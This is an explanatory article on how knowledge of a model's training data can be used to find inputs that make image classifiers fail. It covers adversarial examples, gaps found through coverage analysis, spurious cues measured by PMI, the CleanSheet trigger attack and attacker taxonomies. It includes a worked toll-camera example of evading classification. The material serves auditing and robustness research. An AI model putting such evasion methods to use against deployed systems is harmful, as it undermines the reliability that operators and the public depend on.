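# Using knowledge of a model's training data to design inputs that make it fail

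## What does it mean to attack a model through its training data?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples, called its training set, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. To build a model that names road signs, engineers collect photographs of signs, label each one with the correct name, and run a learning algorithm on the collection. The algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model's answers mostly match the labels. A brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) similarly describes training as updating a statistical model with more data about how inputs relate to outputs. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and the model is used on photographs that nobody has labelled.

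How well a model handles a given kind of input depends on the training distribution, which is the kinds of cases in the training set and how often each appears. Suppose a model is trained on photographs of signs, and nineteen in twenty were taken in daylight. Mistakes on night scenes then barely affect the total error, so training does little to correct them. The developers may not notice, because they usually measure accuracy on photographs held back from the same collection, which also include few night scenes.

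*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of research on attacks of this kind, describes machine learning as a pipeline in which training data X yield parameters θ, and the model uses θ to turn a new input x into an output ŷ. Someone who wants a wrong ŷ can corrupt X so that the model learns something false, which is called poisoning. They can also leave the training alone and give the finished model an x that causes the error, which is called evasion. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction between the training stage and the deployment stage in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

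An attack through knowledge of the training data is a form of evasion. The attacker reads the training data X without changing it and uses what they learn to choose the input x. Reading the data is much easier than changing it. Many developers train on public collections that anyone can download, and Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hijacking Attacks against Neural Networks by Analyzing Training Data*, argue that checking that a target's training set includes public data is typically far easier than making sure that it includes poisoned examples.

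### Weights, queries and data

Before choosing x, an attacker would like to know how the model will respond. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020), which tests nine defences for image classifiers, separates three sources of that knowledge. Attackers with weight access have the model's parameters, so they can compute the gradient and use it to work out how to change an input to push the output toward a mistake. Those with query access can send inputs to the model before the real attempt and use the outputs to adjust the attack. Those with data access have some or all of the training examples. The standard approach in this literature is to train a stand-in model, usually called a surrogate, on those examples and find inputs that fool it. The attacker hopes these inputs will transfer, meaning that they will fool the target as well. One attack listed in the paper, called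 the pure black-box attack, requires only the data.

Researchers call an attacker with inside knowledge "white-box" and one without it "black-box", but they disagree about where the training data belong. Vassilev and colleagues count them as part of white-box knowledge. Cen and Alur (2024), discussing what auditors of AI systems need to see in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that white-box access typically covers the weights, the training procedure and the source code but not the data. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, classify the data separately as "outside-the-box" access, together with code, documentation and the results of internal tests. Mahmood and colleagues count even an attacker who holds the whole training set as black-box, because the weights remain secret. So a reader can't tell from the term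 "black-box" alone whether the attacker had the data.

The same training set can produce many models that differ in accuracy, fairness or robustness. Cen and Alur conclude that an auditor often cannot establish how a system behaves from the training data alone, and they recommend query access as the minimum for a meaningful audit. Attackers have an easier task than auditors because they need only one failing input, not an assessment of the whole system. But without queries, they cannot check beforehand whether a particular model has the weakness they inferred from the data.

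### Adversarial examples and adversarial outliers

Most research on evasion concerns the adversarial example, an ordinary input with a tiny change. In the notation of Mahmood and colleagues, a classifier F gives an image x its correct label l, and the attacker looks for noise η such that the altered image x′ = x + η satisfies two conditions:

F(x′) ≠ l and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ d.

The first condition is that the model misclassifies the changed image or, in a targeted attack, gives the specific wrong answer the attacker chose. The second is that the total change stays below a limit d, small enough that people can barely see it.

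An adversarial outlier, by contrast, is a valid input, such as a real photograph of a real sign, that the attacker chose or built because it falls in a gap and the model gets it wrong. A gap is a group, or a combination of attributes, with few or no training examples. Let g be such a combination (a stop sign, at night, half under snow), n(g) the number of training examples in it, and c(x) the true label of x. The attacker wants an x in g where n(g) is zero or close to it and F(x) ≠ c(x). The definition requires no original image and no limit d. Instead, it requires the input to be valid, meaning that a competent person can still tell what it shows. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* defines adversarial examples broadly enough to include both kinds, as inputs supplied at test time with the intention of causing a mistake, but the narrower sense is more common.

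The two kinds of input also take different resources to make. To find the right noise, an attacker needs gradients, a series of queries, or a stand-in model to practise on. An attacker who knows that the training data contains no snowy signs only needs to photograph one. The model may still classify that photo correctly, despite the gap in its training data.

Besides finding gaps in a dataset, an attacker can learn which features go with which label. A feature closely associated with one label in the training data is a cue, whether or not it determines the label. For example, the octagonal outline of a stop sign is a reliable cue. If nearly every stop sign in the dataset stands in front of a hedge, the hedge is also a cue, though an unreliable one.

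Attackers exploit a cue by putting it where it does not belong. CleanSheet, an attack by Ge and colleagues, uses valid cues, meaning features that really do indicate a class. For example, images labeled "elephant" contain ears, tusks and a trunk, so an accurate model must respond strongly to those features. CleanSheet trains several stand-in models on data that the target also learned from, and extracts from them a single pattern, called a trigger, that carries the features of the chosen class. The attacker can then lay the trigger over any picture, and the target will often name the chosen class instead of what the picture shows. The method uses neither the target's weights nor any queries to it.

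An attacker can exploit a gap by presenting a case that the training data barely covers, or exploit a cue by adding something the model learned to weigh heavily. In practice the two overlap. If hedges in the training data almost always appear behind stop signs, the data contains few examples of hedges behind other signs, so the cue has also created a gap.

In 2018 Brian Sadler, a senior scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, told Breaking Defense, "If I know your data, I can create ways to fake out your system." The quote appears in *Big Bad Data*, an article about unreliable data in national security, whose reporter took Sadler to mean a system's likely blind spots. Sadler's own example was tape on a stop sign that makes a machine read it as a yield sign, which is closer to an adversarial example and can be tried without the dataset. He was giving an expert opinion and cited no experiment.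 *Big Bad Data* also makes the weaker claim that adversaries who know the training set at least have a head start, and adds that many datasets are widely shared because good data are so hard to get.

### How much of the data?

Attackers can have different levels of access to a model's training data. At the highest level, they have the full training set, as when the developer used only a public dataset. Ge and colleagues mention leaks as another route, along with fine-tuning, where a developer starts from someone else's published model and so inherits the effects of a known dataset. At the next level, attackers have part of the training set. Below that, they have none of the training examples but can draw a new sample from the same distribution, with the same sorts of cases in the same proportions. Further down, they have related data in different proportions.

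Attackers with the least access have no training examples, only summary statistics or documentation, such as a count of photographs by country or a model card, which is a short public description of a model. Casper and colleagues point out that auditors learn much less from a model card than they would from full records of training and testing. But they argue that details of method still help testers decide what to look for, since knowing that an unrepresentative group of people produced the training data suggests which social biases to test for. They are writing about auditors, but an attacker can read the same document. Developers of language models often publish a knowledge cutoff, roughly the date of the most recent training text. This date may reveal a gap, because later events are missing from the data. Cen and Alur caution that a single date may obscure how up to date the model is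 on different tasks.

How much an attack weakens when the attacker has less access to the target's training data depends on whether it uses cues or gaps. Ge and colleagues measured this loss for cues. They split the CIFAR-10 training images, 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, into ten parts and gave the attacker and the target different shares. When the two shares had no images in common, the trigger still sent 93.88% of test images to the class the attacker wanted. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, the figure was 75.81%. But the attacker and target shared some images in the worst CIFAR-100 run, which reached only 39.11%, so overlap alone does not explain the success rate.

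Another test used a split in which the two sides' data followed different distributions, and the average over 18 target models was 95.43%. This represents only mild ignorance of the training data, since both sides still drew on the same collection with the same ten classes.

A sample of the training data is a less reliable guide to gaps than to common patterns, because a case missing from the sample may be present in the full set. Suppose the full set holds k examples of some combination and the attacker sees a random tenth of the data. The chance that the attacker sees none of them is about 0.9 to the power k, or 12% for k = 20. Over thousands of such combinations, this produces many false gaps. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) warn in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* that attackers with a subset or an approximation of the training data may aim at gaps that the target does not have,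 and so overestimate how well their attack will work. Summary statistics can be more useful than a sample for finding gaps, because a count of zero over the full dataset shows that the case is absent, but this requires that somebody tabulated the right attributes.

### Sorting attackers by what they know

Suciu and colleagues wanted a more exact description of attackers because earlier papers had used the same words for different people. One paper's black-box attacker knew every feature the model used, while another's had only the raw data. Their FAIL model rates an attacker on four separate scales:

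- Features: which properties of the input the attacker knows about.
- Algorithm: how much the attacker knows about the learning method and the parameters.
- Instances: which training examples the attacker has.
- Leverage: which features of an input the attacker can actually change.

The questions about instances are whether the attacker knows all or part of the training set, and whether the known examples are enough to train a robust classifier.

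NIST's coarser scheme sorts attackers into three categories. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture, and a black-box attacker as one with minimal knowledge or none, who may be able to send queries. Gray-box attackers fall in between. Examples include an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, one who has the model but not its training data, and one who knows the feature representation and has data distributed identically to the training set. They refer to FAIL as a way to subdivide the gray-box category.

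In NIST's terms, someone with the complete dataset but no weights and no queries is a gray-box attacker, and so is someone with the weights and no data, although the two would work quite differently. The FAIL scales distinguish them, because the first is high on instances and low on algorithm, while the second is low on instances and high on algorithm. Leverage matters as well, because a gap in the training data is useless to attackers who cannot produce an input that falls in it. Anybody can photograph a sign in the snow, but other inputs can be harder to produce. Suciu and colleagues note that a program that predicts which software flaws hackers will exploit may take its features from several vulnerability databases, and an attacker may have no control over what those contain.

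Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) applied a grid of this sort in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey of 164 published attacks on image classifiers in which the attacker lacks the weights. They sorted the attacks on four axes. The first is whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt. The second is whether the target returns only the predicted label, the confidence scores for the top few labels, or the scores for all of them. The third is the quality of the attacker's data, meaning how far its distribution overlaps with that of the target's training data. The fourth is the quantity of that data, which they count as sufficient if the attacker can train a decent model on it.

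| Attacker's own data | No queries | Queries, label only | Queries, top scores | Queries, all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap, few or none | attacks exist | attacks exist | one attack | attacks exist |
| No overlap, plentiful | none found | none found | none found | none found |
| Partial overlap, few | attacks exist | none found | none found | attacks exist |
| Partial overlap, plentiful | none found | none found | none found | none found |
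| Same distribution, few | attacks exist | attacks exist | none found | attacks exist |
| Same distribution, plentiful | attacks exist | attacks exist | none found | attacks exist |

Half of the 24 combinations are empty. Suya and colleagues are most struck by the empty row for plentiful data with partial overlap, which they think is perhaps the most relevant case in practice. Attackers can seldom sample from a company's private collection, but they can gather any number of roughly similar images from the internet. The column for top scores is also nearly empty, although many commercial services return exactly those scores.

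Some of these cells may be empty because they are hard to fill. To test this, the team adapted a strong existing attack to the top-scores setting. The adapted attack clearly beat the only earlier attack designed for that setting as the number of queries grew, but it mostly lost to a method that uses less information, only the label.

The grid has two drawbacks for attacks on gaps in the training data. First, Suya and colleagues define the attacker's goal as adding a bounded perturbation to an image, which excludes adversarial outliers. Second, the attacks they surveyed use data mainly to train stand-ins and other helper models, so the grid counts a copy of the training set and a fresh sample from the same distribution as equal in quality, although only the full copy shows for certain what is missing. Someone who has read the dataset's statistics but has no images would be placed in the top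 row, with attackers who know nothing about the data.

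## How does an attacker find the gaps in a dataset?

Many datasets come with a table that describes each example. A collection of traffic photographs, for instance, might list the kind of vehicle, the time of day and the weather for every picture. An attacker who has such a table can find gaps by counting the examples of each kind. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018) present a systematic way to do this, called coverage analysis, in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*. They wrote for people who own or use datasets and want to know what is missing. They also warn, without testing any attack, that poorly covered regions give an attacker opportunities to create inputs that the model will misclassify.

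### Counting combinations of attributes

In coverage analysis, a pattern P fixes the values of some attributes and leaves the others open. For example, "van, at night, with or without a roof load" fixes two of three attributes. The coverage of P, written cov(P), is the number of training examples that match P. The analyst picks a threshold τ, and P is uncovered if cov(P) < τ.

Any pattern narrower than an uncovered one is also uncovered. If a dataset has too few vans at night, it also has too few vans at night with a roof load. To keep the list short, Asudeh and colleagues report only the maximal uncovered patterns, meaning those for which every more general pattern is covered.

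For example, a hypothetical toll camera has to tell cars from vans. Its developers trained it on 1,000 images, and the analyst sets τ = 30.

| | Day, no load | Day, roof load | Night, no load | Night, roof load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 620 | 90 | 180 | 40 |
| Van | 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The gaps in this dataset first appear when attributes are counted in pairs. Each value passes the threshold of 30 images on its own, with 930 cars and 70 vans, 780 day images and 220 night images, and 860 vehicles without a roof load and 140 with one. But no image shows a van at night, and only 10 show a van with a roof load. Both patterns are maximal, because each value in them passes the threshold alone. The other ten pairs are covered, the smallest being roof loads at night with 40 images. Three full combinations also fall below 30, but each lies inside one of the two gaps. A van driver who wants to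 pay the car toll would therefore try driving at night or with a load on the roof, though the counts don't show whether the camera errs in those cases.

The result depends on the threshold τ. Asudeh and colleagues suggest about 30, a statistical rule of thumb, and cite a sampling textbook that recommends 20 to 50 cases for each minor subgroup. *Explanatory Debiasing* (2025), a paper on filling gaps with generated data, notes that analysts usually set the threshold by studying when the model overfits or underfits, and it uses 200 in a medical example. With τ = 200, the toll camera would have three maximal gaps: all vans, all roof loads, and night images without a load. With τ = 5, the only gap would be vans at night. An attacker can skip the threshold, sort the patterns by count, and start with those that have no examples.

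Another measure, which the survey *Representation Bias in Data* (2022) calls the representation rate, is the size of one group divided by the size of another. For vans and cars it is 70/930, or about 0.08, so a rule requiring at least 0.8 would flag vans. But a low rate does not mean that the model has seen too few vans to learn from, since the rate would be the same in a dataset a thousand times larger, with 70,000 vans.

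### Searching without counting everything

An attribute with c possible values multiplies the number of patterns by c + 1, because a pattern can set the attribute to any one of those values or leave it open. So d yes/no attributes give 3^d patterns. The toll camera example has 27 patterns, and a dataset with 17 yes/no attributes has about 129 million.

The search does not have to count the matches for every pattern, because fixing one more attribute can never increase the number of matches. If a pattern is uncovered, so are all narrower versions of it, and if it is covered, so are all more general ones. Asudeh and colleagues built three algorithms on this property.

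Pattern-Breaker works from the general to the specific. For the toll camera, it counts the whole dataset, then the six single values, then the twelve pairs. When it reaches vans at night, it records the gap and skips the narrower patterns inside it. It counts 24 of the 27 patterns. Skipping saves little work here, but it saves a lot when a broad gap contains thousands of narrower patterns. To avoid generating the same pattern more than once, the algorithm puts the attributes in a fixed order and fills in only those that come after the last one already filled in.

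Pattern-Combiner counts the full combinations in a single pass over the data, then works upward, adding those counts to get the counts for the patterns above. For example, the count for vans with a roof load is 10 by day plus 0 by night. It stops moving up wherever it reaches a covered pattern, so it is fast when few patterns are uncovered, while Pattern-Breaker is better suited to broad gaps. DeepDiver moves straight down until it reaches an uncovered pattern, climbs from there to a maximal one, and then removes everything above and below that maximal pattern from the search.

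All three algorithms handled up to 17 attributes of a million Airbnb listings in under two minutes. With 35 attributes, DeepDiver finished in about ten seconds when limited to patterns that fix the values of at most two. If the attributes are all yes/no, that limit leaves 2,451 patterns out of roughly 50 quadrillion.

An attacker who checks only pairs of conditions would miss a failure that takes three or four at once. However, *TestifAI* (2026), which describes a method for testing deep-learning systems, notes that combinatorial testing generally assumes that most failures involve only a few factors. That is one reason to begin with short patterns, and another is that they are easier to satisfy. Any van at night fits one of the toll camera's gaps, while a gap that fixes six attributes requires the attacker to arrange all six.

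Real datasets have many gaps. Asudeh and colleagues examined records of 6,889 criminal defendants, which the news organization ProPublica had collected to investigate software for predicting reoffending. They used sex, age group, race and marital status, with τ = 10. Each value was covered on its own, but the data had 65 maximal gaps, 19 of which fixed only two attributes. For example, the data included only two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had reoffended several times. In a sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes and τ = 50, the team found several thousand maximal gaps. Most of these fixed five or six attributes, and fewer than forty fixed two.

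The time needed to list every gap grows at least in proportion to the number of gaps, which can grow exponentially. In the worst case the team constructed, a table with just 20 rows and 20 yes/no attributes has 184,776 maximal gaps.

### Impossible and harmless gaps

Most of these gaps are probably useless to an attacker. Some describe things that cannot exist, such as a pregnant man. Asudeh and colleagues, who give this example, have a human expert write validation rules that exclude such combinations. For the defendants' data, the rules excluded anyone under 20 who was not single and anyone whose marital status was unknown.

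Many of the gaps in a dataset can be combinations that never occur in reality. *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026) measured how well training images cover each pairing of a class with a visual concept. In CUB, a collection of bird photographs, 53.9% of the pairs had no coverage. Many of those pairs presumably never occur in nature, since a species with no red feathers will never have a red breast. Coverage was below 0.05 for 26.9% of pairs in CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, and for 33.9% in Derm7pt, a set of skin lesions. Resampling the data to balance the classes left the pairs' ranking by coverage largely unchanged, so rare classes did not explain the pattern.

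An attacker can remove many impossible cases by comparing the training set with a second dataset collected where the model will operate. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) gives a measure for this. Let S^t be the set of combinations of t attribute values that appear in the training data, and T^t the set that appears in the other data. The set difference combinatorial coverage is

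|T^t \ S^t| / |T^t|,

which is the share of combinations in the second dataset that the training data lack. Suppose the attacker photographs traffic at the toll plaza for a week and sees all twelve pairs. One of them, vans at night, is missing from the training set, so the measure is 1/12. Everything on the resulting list has already occurred at least once in the real world. The measure misses vans with roof loads, however, because it treats a combination with 10 training images as present.

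Other gaps are possible but harmless. *Representation Bias in Data* points out that missing examples matter little where the model can infer the right answer from similar cases. An attacker can't tell these gaps from the ones that cause errors by counting examples alone.

The counts also become less informative when attributes have many values. Asudeh and colleagues used a catalogue of 116,300 diamonds with seven attributes, such as cut, color and clarity, whose values can be combined in 100,800 ways. Even with the most favorable spread, fewer than 4% of those combinations could contain 30 diamonds. Almost every combination at that level of detail is a gap, so the attacker learns little from finding one.

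### Images and text without attribute labels

Most large collections of images and text have no table of attributes, but an attacker can still measure how far an input lies from the training examples. Comparing images pixel by pixel works poorly, because a small shift of the camera changes most of the pixels but not what the picture shows. Researchers instead compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network uses to represent inputs, with similar inputs close together.

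Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, take the mean distance from an input to its k nearest training examples:

D(x) = (1/k) Σ ‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖, summed over i = 1, …, k.

Here h is the network that produces the embeddings, and x₁ to x_k are the training examples whose embeddings lie closest to that of x. With k = 3, a daytime photo of a car might lie at distances 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 from its nearest neighbors, so D = 0.3. A photo of a van at night might lie at 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, so D = 0.9. The same formula works for text if h embeds sentences or documents, although an attacker can also search text collections directly for words and phrases.

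An attacker without the target's weights must use another network for h. Zhang and colleagues found that the choice of k made little difference, and that networks trained in two different ways gave very similar results. This is mildly encouraging for the attacker but doesn't show that an unrelated network would work as well.

To interpret a distance, the attacker needs to know what distances are normal for the dataset. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) uses a variant of the measure to recognize inputs unlike the training data. It scales every embedding to length one, takes only the distance to the k-th nearest example, and sets a cutoff that about 95% of familiar images pass. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes how to set such a cutoff. With 1,000 reference images, the analyst computes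 each image's distance to its k-th nearest neighbor, sorts the distances from smallest to largest, and uses the 950th as the cutoff.

Sun and colleagues tested their version by showing images from five unrelated collections to a network trained on CIFAR-10. On average, 29.15% of the foreign images passed as familiar, compared with 37.94% for a rival method that assumes each class forms a bell-shaped cloud. When they trained the network to pull the embeddings of each class together, the figure for their method fell to 11.07%. But even with this training, it was 38.83% for images from CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10. These figures also depend on the trained network's own embeddings, which an attacker usually wouldn't have. And a van at night resembles the toll camera's training images much more than a texture or a house number resembles CIFAR-10, so measuring distance will probably miss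 many of the gaps that coverage analysis finds.

Distance also differs from coverage analysis in that it only scores inputs the attacker already has. The attacker must gather candidate photographs, rank them by distance and look through the top of the list, which is likely to include corrupted files and blank frames as well as useful cases. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) computes the mean distance separately for each region of an image, so the scores indicate which part of the scene is unfamiliar.

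### Why density is misleading

Another way to find gaps is to estimate the probability density of the training data and look for inputs where it is low. Zhang and colleagues tried this with kernel density estimation, a standard technique that places a small bump of probability on every training example and adds up the bumps. It worked poorly, which they blame on the embeddings having hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

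Splitting each of 20 dimensions in half divides the space into 2^20 cells, a little over a million. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 can occupy at most 5% of them. The network in the tests by Sun and colleagues used 512 dimensions, so practically every cell is empty, and the estimate at any point depends mostly on how wide the analyst made the bumps.

Some generative models compute a density for any image directly, but they can give high densities to images unlike their training data. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) discusses a model trained on CIFAR-10, which contains pictures of things such as frogs, horses and ships. The model gives photographs of house numbers a higher density than its own training data, although it never generates anything that looks like a house number.

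They conjecture that this happens because, in many dimensions, the region of highest density can contain very little of the total probability. In a d-dimensional bell curve with a standard deviation of one in each dimension, the density is highest at the center, but almost all samples lie at a distance of about √d from it because the region near the center has so little volume. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, so that distance is about 55. If the center is a plain gray image, that image has the highest density, but the model will essentially never produce it.

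*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) adds that the failure is particularly common with images simpler than the training data. An attacker who searched for low density could therefore miss a plain-looking gap, such as a dark photograph of a van. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest checking whether an input's density is close to the usual value for the training data, so that unusually high values also count as suspicious. This worked in several of the hard cases, but results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models.

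### Measuring cues

To find cues, an attacker looks for features that occur with a label more often than chance would predict. A common measure is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a feature f and a label y:

PMI(f, y) = log₂ [ p(f, y) / (p(f) · p(y)) ],

where p(f, y) is the share of examples that have both, and p(f) and p(y) are the shares that have each. If the feature and the label are independent, PMI is zero. It is positive if they occur together more often than that, and negative if less often.

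Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs of road signs. Stop signs appear in 100 of them, hedges in 120, and both in 90. If hedges and stop signs appeared independently, about 12 photographs would show both. The actual number is 7.5 times that, so the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log₂ 7.5, or about 2.9 bits, and the hedge is a strong cue for "stop sign".

Rare features can produce high scores by chance. If a red mailbox appears in only one photograph, and that photograph shows a stop sign, the mailbox's PMI is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, which is higher than the hedge's. The attacker should therefore ignore features that occur only a few times.

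PMI can also understate a cue for a common label. In the toll camera's data, all 220 night images show cars, so darkness predicts "car" perfectly. But 93% of all images show cars, so the PMI of night and "car" is only 0.1 bits. The share of night images labeled "car", which is 100%, shows the cue more clearly.

PMI also doesn't replace the search for gaps, because it can miss some of them. Vans and night never occur together in the toll data, so their PMI is minus infinity and the gap is obvious. But vans and roof loads have a PMI of 0.03 bits, close to the zero expected if the two were independent. The dataset has only 10 images of vans with roof loads because both are uncommon.

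Auditors of datasets use closely related measures. *The Gold in Bias* (2026), which sets out ways to check AI systems during design, recommends using correlation or mutual information to flag features that act as proxies, such as a zip code that predicts race. Mutual information is the average PMI over all combinations of feature and label, weighted by how often each occurs. None of these measures distinguishes valid cues from accidental ones, and the octagonal outline of a stop sign, a valid cue, would score even higher than the hedge.

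### Attributes nobody recorded

Coverage counts and PMI can only reveal gaps in attributes that someone has recorded. The toll camera's table has no column for snow, so no pattern can show that snow is missing. A column can also hide a gap by grouping different cases together, as when dusk is filed under "day".

*Mining the Minoria* (Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2024) looks for rare groups in tables of numbers without knowing what defines them. Ordinary clustering tends to miss these groups because they have too few members to form a cluster. The method instead combines the existing columns into a weighted score for each row and searches for weights that give a skewed distribution with a long tail. It measures skew as 3(mean − median)/standard deviation. In an example with basketball players, a combination of height and salary produces a tail that consists mostly of women, although the table has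 no column for sex. The method then keeps only the tails where a model trained on the data performs badly, so an attacker would need to train a stand-in model. Finally, a human reviews the misclassified cases and decides whether they form a real group.

For images, newer tools create the missing columns automatically. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) starts from the embeddings of CLIP, a public network that matches pictures with captions. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, learns to represent each embedding with only a few active units out of many thousands, so each unit tends to correspond to one recognizable thing, such as sand or a turtle's shell. A language model names each unit from the images that activate it most. Averaging the activations over all images of a class then gives a profile of what appears with that class.

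In ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, about 75% of the images of leatherback sea turtles are on beaches and only 15% are underwater. The tool also found that mannequins often appear with necklaces and that ice rinks are associated with New York City. An attacker could exploit each association as a cue or take it as a hint of what the dataset may lack, such as ice rinks in other cities.

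ConceptScope also tries to separate valid cues from accidental ones, which PMI cannot do. It masks a concept in the image and measures how much CLIP's confidence in the class falls, then shows CLIP only that concept and measures how much confidence remains. It treats concepts that score well above average on these tests as part of the class, and the rest as context. If a context concept appears unusually strongly within the class, ConceptScope counts it as a bias.

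The automatic columns contain errors. Choi and Lim tested ConceptScope on six datasets with known attributes, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and false detections. It averaged 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the better of two methods that start from model-written captions. It scored only 0.55 on facial emotions and 0.57 on textures, and it cannot find concepts that CLIP does not represent. Such errors would carry over into coverage analysis. If a tool recognized only half of 50 images of vans at night, the count would drop to 25 and the attacker would see a gap that does not exist.

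Published audit reports may make gaps easier for attackers to find. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) asks auditors to state which important cases or conditions their data lack and how that limits their conclusions. This applies to the data used in the audit, but if they come from the same source as the training set, the report could also reveal gaps in the training set. *The Gold in Bias* cautions that quantitative measures of a dataset's completeness are still limited.

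Higher coverage does not guarantee that a tester, or an attacker, will find more failures. *M³-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, judges a set of tests by the failures it exposes. It cites earlier evidence that activating more of a network's internal units during testing does not reliably find more defects. Because that evidence concerns coverage of the network's units, it is only weak evidence about coverage of the training data.

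Another kind of automated auditor doesn't use the training data. AuditDM, the system in *Differences That Matter* (2025), probes a model that handles images and text until it finds failures, and it identified weaknesses in the open models PaliGemma2 and Gemma3. It has to run the model, but it returns actual errors, while a list of gaps in the data shows only where the model might fail. Choi and Lim note a drawback of methods that look for bias in a model's errors on a fixed set of test images. If every bird in the test set also appears against the ocean, the test can't reveal that the model relies on the water, but a count of the training images would show the imbalance.

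## When does a gap in the data become an error in the model?

A list of gaps helps an attacker only if the model gets some of those cases wrong. Suppose vans at night make up 1% of the traffic at the toll plaza. The camera misreads 60% of them and 2% of everything else. Its average error is

0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 2% = 2.58%,

but an attacker who always drives a van at night succeeds 60% of the time. Now suppose the model has learned enough from daytime vans and night-time cars to misread only 3% of vans at night. The average error drops to 2.01%, and the gap is nearly worthless, because the van driver does barely better than anyone else on the road.

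The developers might not see the 2.58% error rate. Like the training set, the photographs they held back for testing probably include no vans at night, so their own test would show an error of about 2%. The vans are probably missing because of how the pictures were collected, rather than by chance. If vans at night are 1% of traffic, a random sample of 1,000 vehicles would miss all of them only about once in 23,000 tries.

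Let p(g) be the share of inputs that belong to group g, and err(g) the model's error rate on that group. The average error is Σ p(g) · err(g), while the worst-group error is the largest err(g), however small p(g) is. Developers usually report the average, but attackers who can choose their own inputs care about the worst group, which may be one that nobody thought to define.

### Too few examples to learn from

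*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) offers a theory of why models fail on rare cases. It treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for example, divide by species, viewpoint and setting. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. The key premise is that a learning algorithm may be unable to predict a subpopulation accurately until it has seen at least one example of it.

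In a dataset of n examples, the borderline subpopulations are those with a frequency of about 1/n. With 1,000 images, a subpopulation that makes up 0.1% of all cases has a 37% chance of being absent and a 37% chance of appearing exactly once. If it appears once, the algorithm cannot distinguish it as a group worth learning from an outlier that will never recur. Feldman concludes that an algorithm must memorize the labels of such single examples, including the outliers, to get close to the lowest possible error.

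In the simplest version of his theory, each subpopulation is a single point and the points have no similarity to one another. Every learning algorithm A then satisfies

err(A) ≥ opt + Σ q_ℓ · m_ℓ(A), summed over ℓ = 1, …, n.

Here err(A) is the expected error on new cases, and opt is the lowest error any algorithm could achieve. The term m_ℓ(A) is the expected number of points that occur ℓ times in the training set and that the trained model gets wrong. Each such point adds q_ℓ to the expected error, where q_ℓ is the expected frequency of a point that occurred ℓ times.

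Feldman considers a case with 50,000 points and 50,000 training examples, where the frequency of the i-th most common point is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples are points that appear only once in the training set. Failing to fit them lowers accuracy by about 7 percentage points.

The term opt matters more to an attacker. In this example, it is about 15% if there are ten equally common labels. All of that error comes from points missing from the training set, because the best algorithm memorizes everything it has seen. It can only guess the labels of the missing points, and it guesses wrong nine times in ten, so practically every gap in this simple version is a source of errors.

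That result assumes that one subpopulation reveals nothing about another. But a real van at night has the outline of a van and the headlights of a car at night, and the training data contain both. Feldman extends the theory to more realistic data, but the extension still requires labels that are hard to infer from the other subpopulations. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

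Some experiments support this. Feldman describes later work with Chiyuan Zhang on three image collections, including ImageNet. They found many pairs of similar, rather unusual images, with one in the training set and the other in the test set. Removing the training image sharply lowered accuracy on the paired test image but had no significant effect on other test images, so in these cases a gap of one example was enough to cause an error.

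The theory also implies that anything that limits memorization will hurt rare groups most. Differential privacy, for example, is a training method that limits how much any single example can influence the model. Feldman cites a model trained this way that scored 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, compared with 92.8% for the same model trained without it. He argues that the drop in accuracy falls mainly on unusual cases. An attacker who knows that the developers used such a method might therefore try groups with a handful of training examples as well as groups with none.

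### A cue that points the wrong way

A model can also fail on a group it has seen dozens of times if a cue in the data suggests the wrong answer. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied this with a dataset called Waterbirds, which they built by pasting birds cut out of the CUB photographs onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land.

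The training set has 4,795 images, and the smallest group is 56 waterbirds on land. With the 95% split, there are roughly 1,060 waterbirds on water, 3,490 landbirds on land and 180 landbirds on water. Even the smallest group exceeds the usual coverage threshold of about 30, so an attacker relying on that threshold would find no gap here.

The team fine-tuned pretrained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds. With standard training, the model classified every training image correctly, including all 56 of waterbirds on land. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but only 60.0% on the worst group. The team weighted each group in the average by its share of the training set, so if the worst group was waterbirds on land, its errors added less than half a percentage point to the average error.

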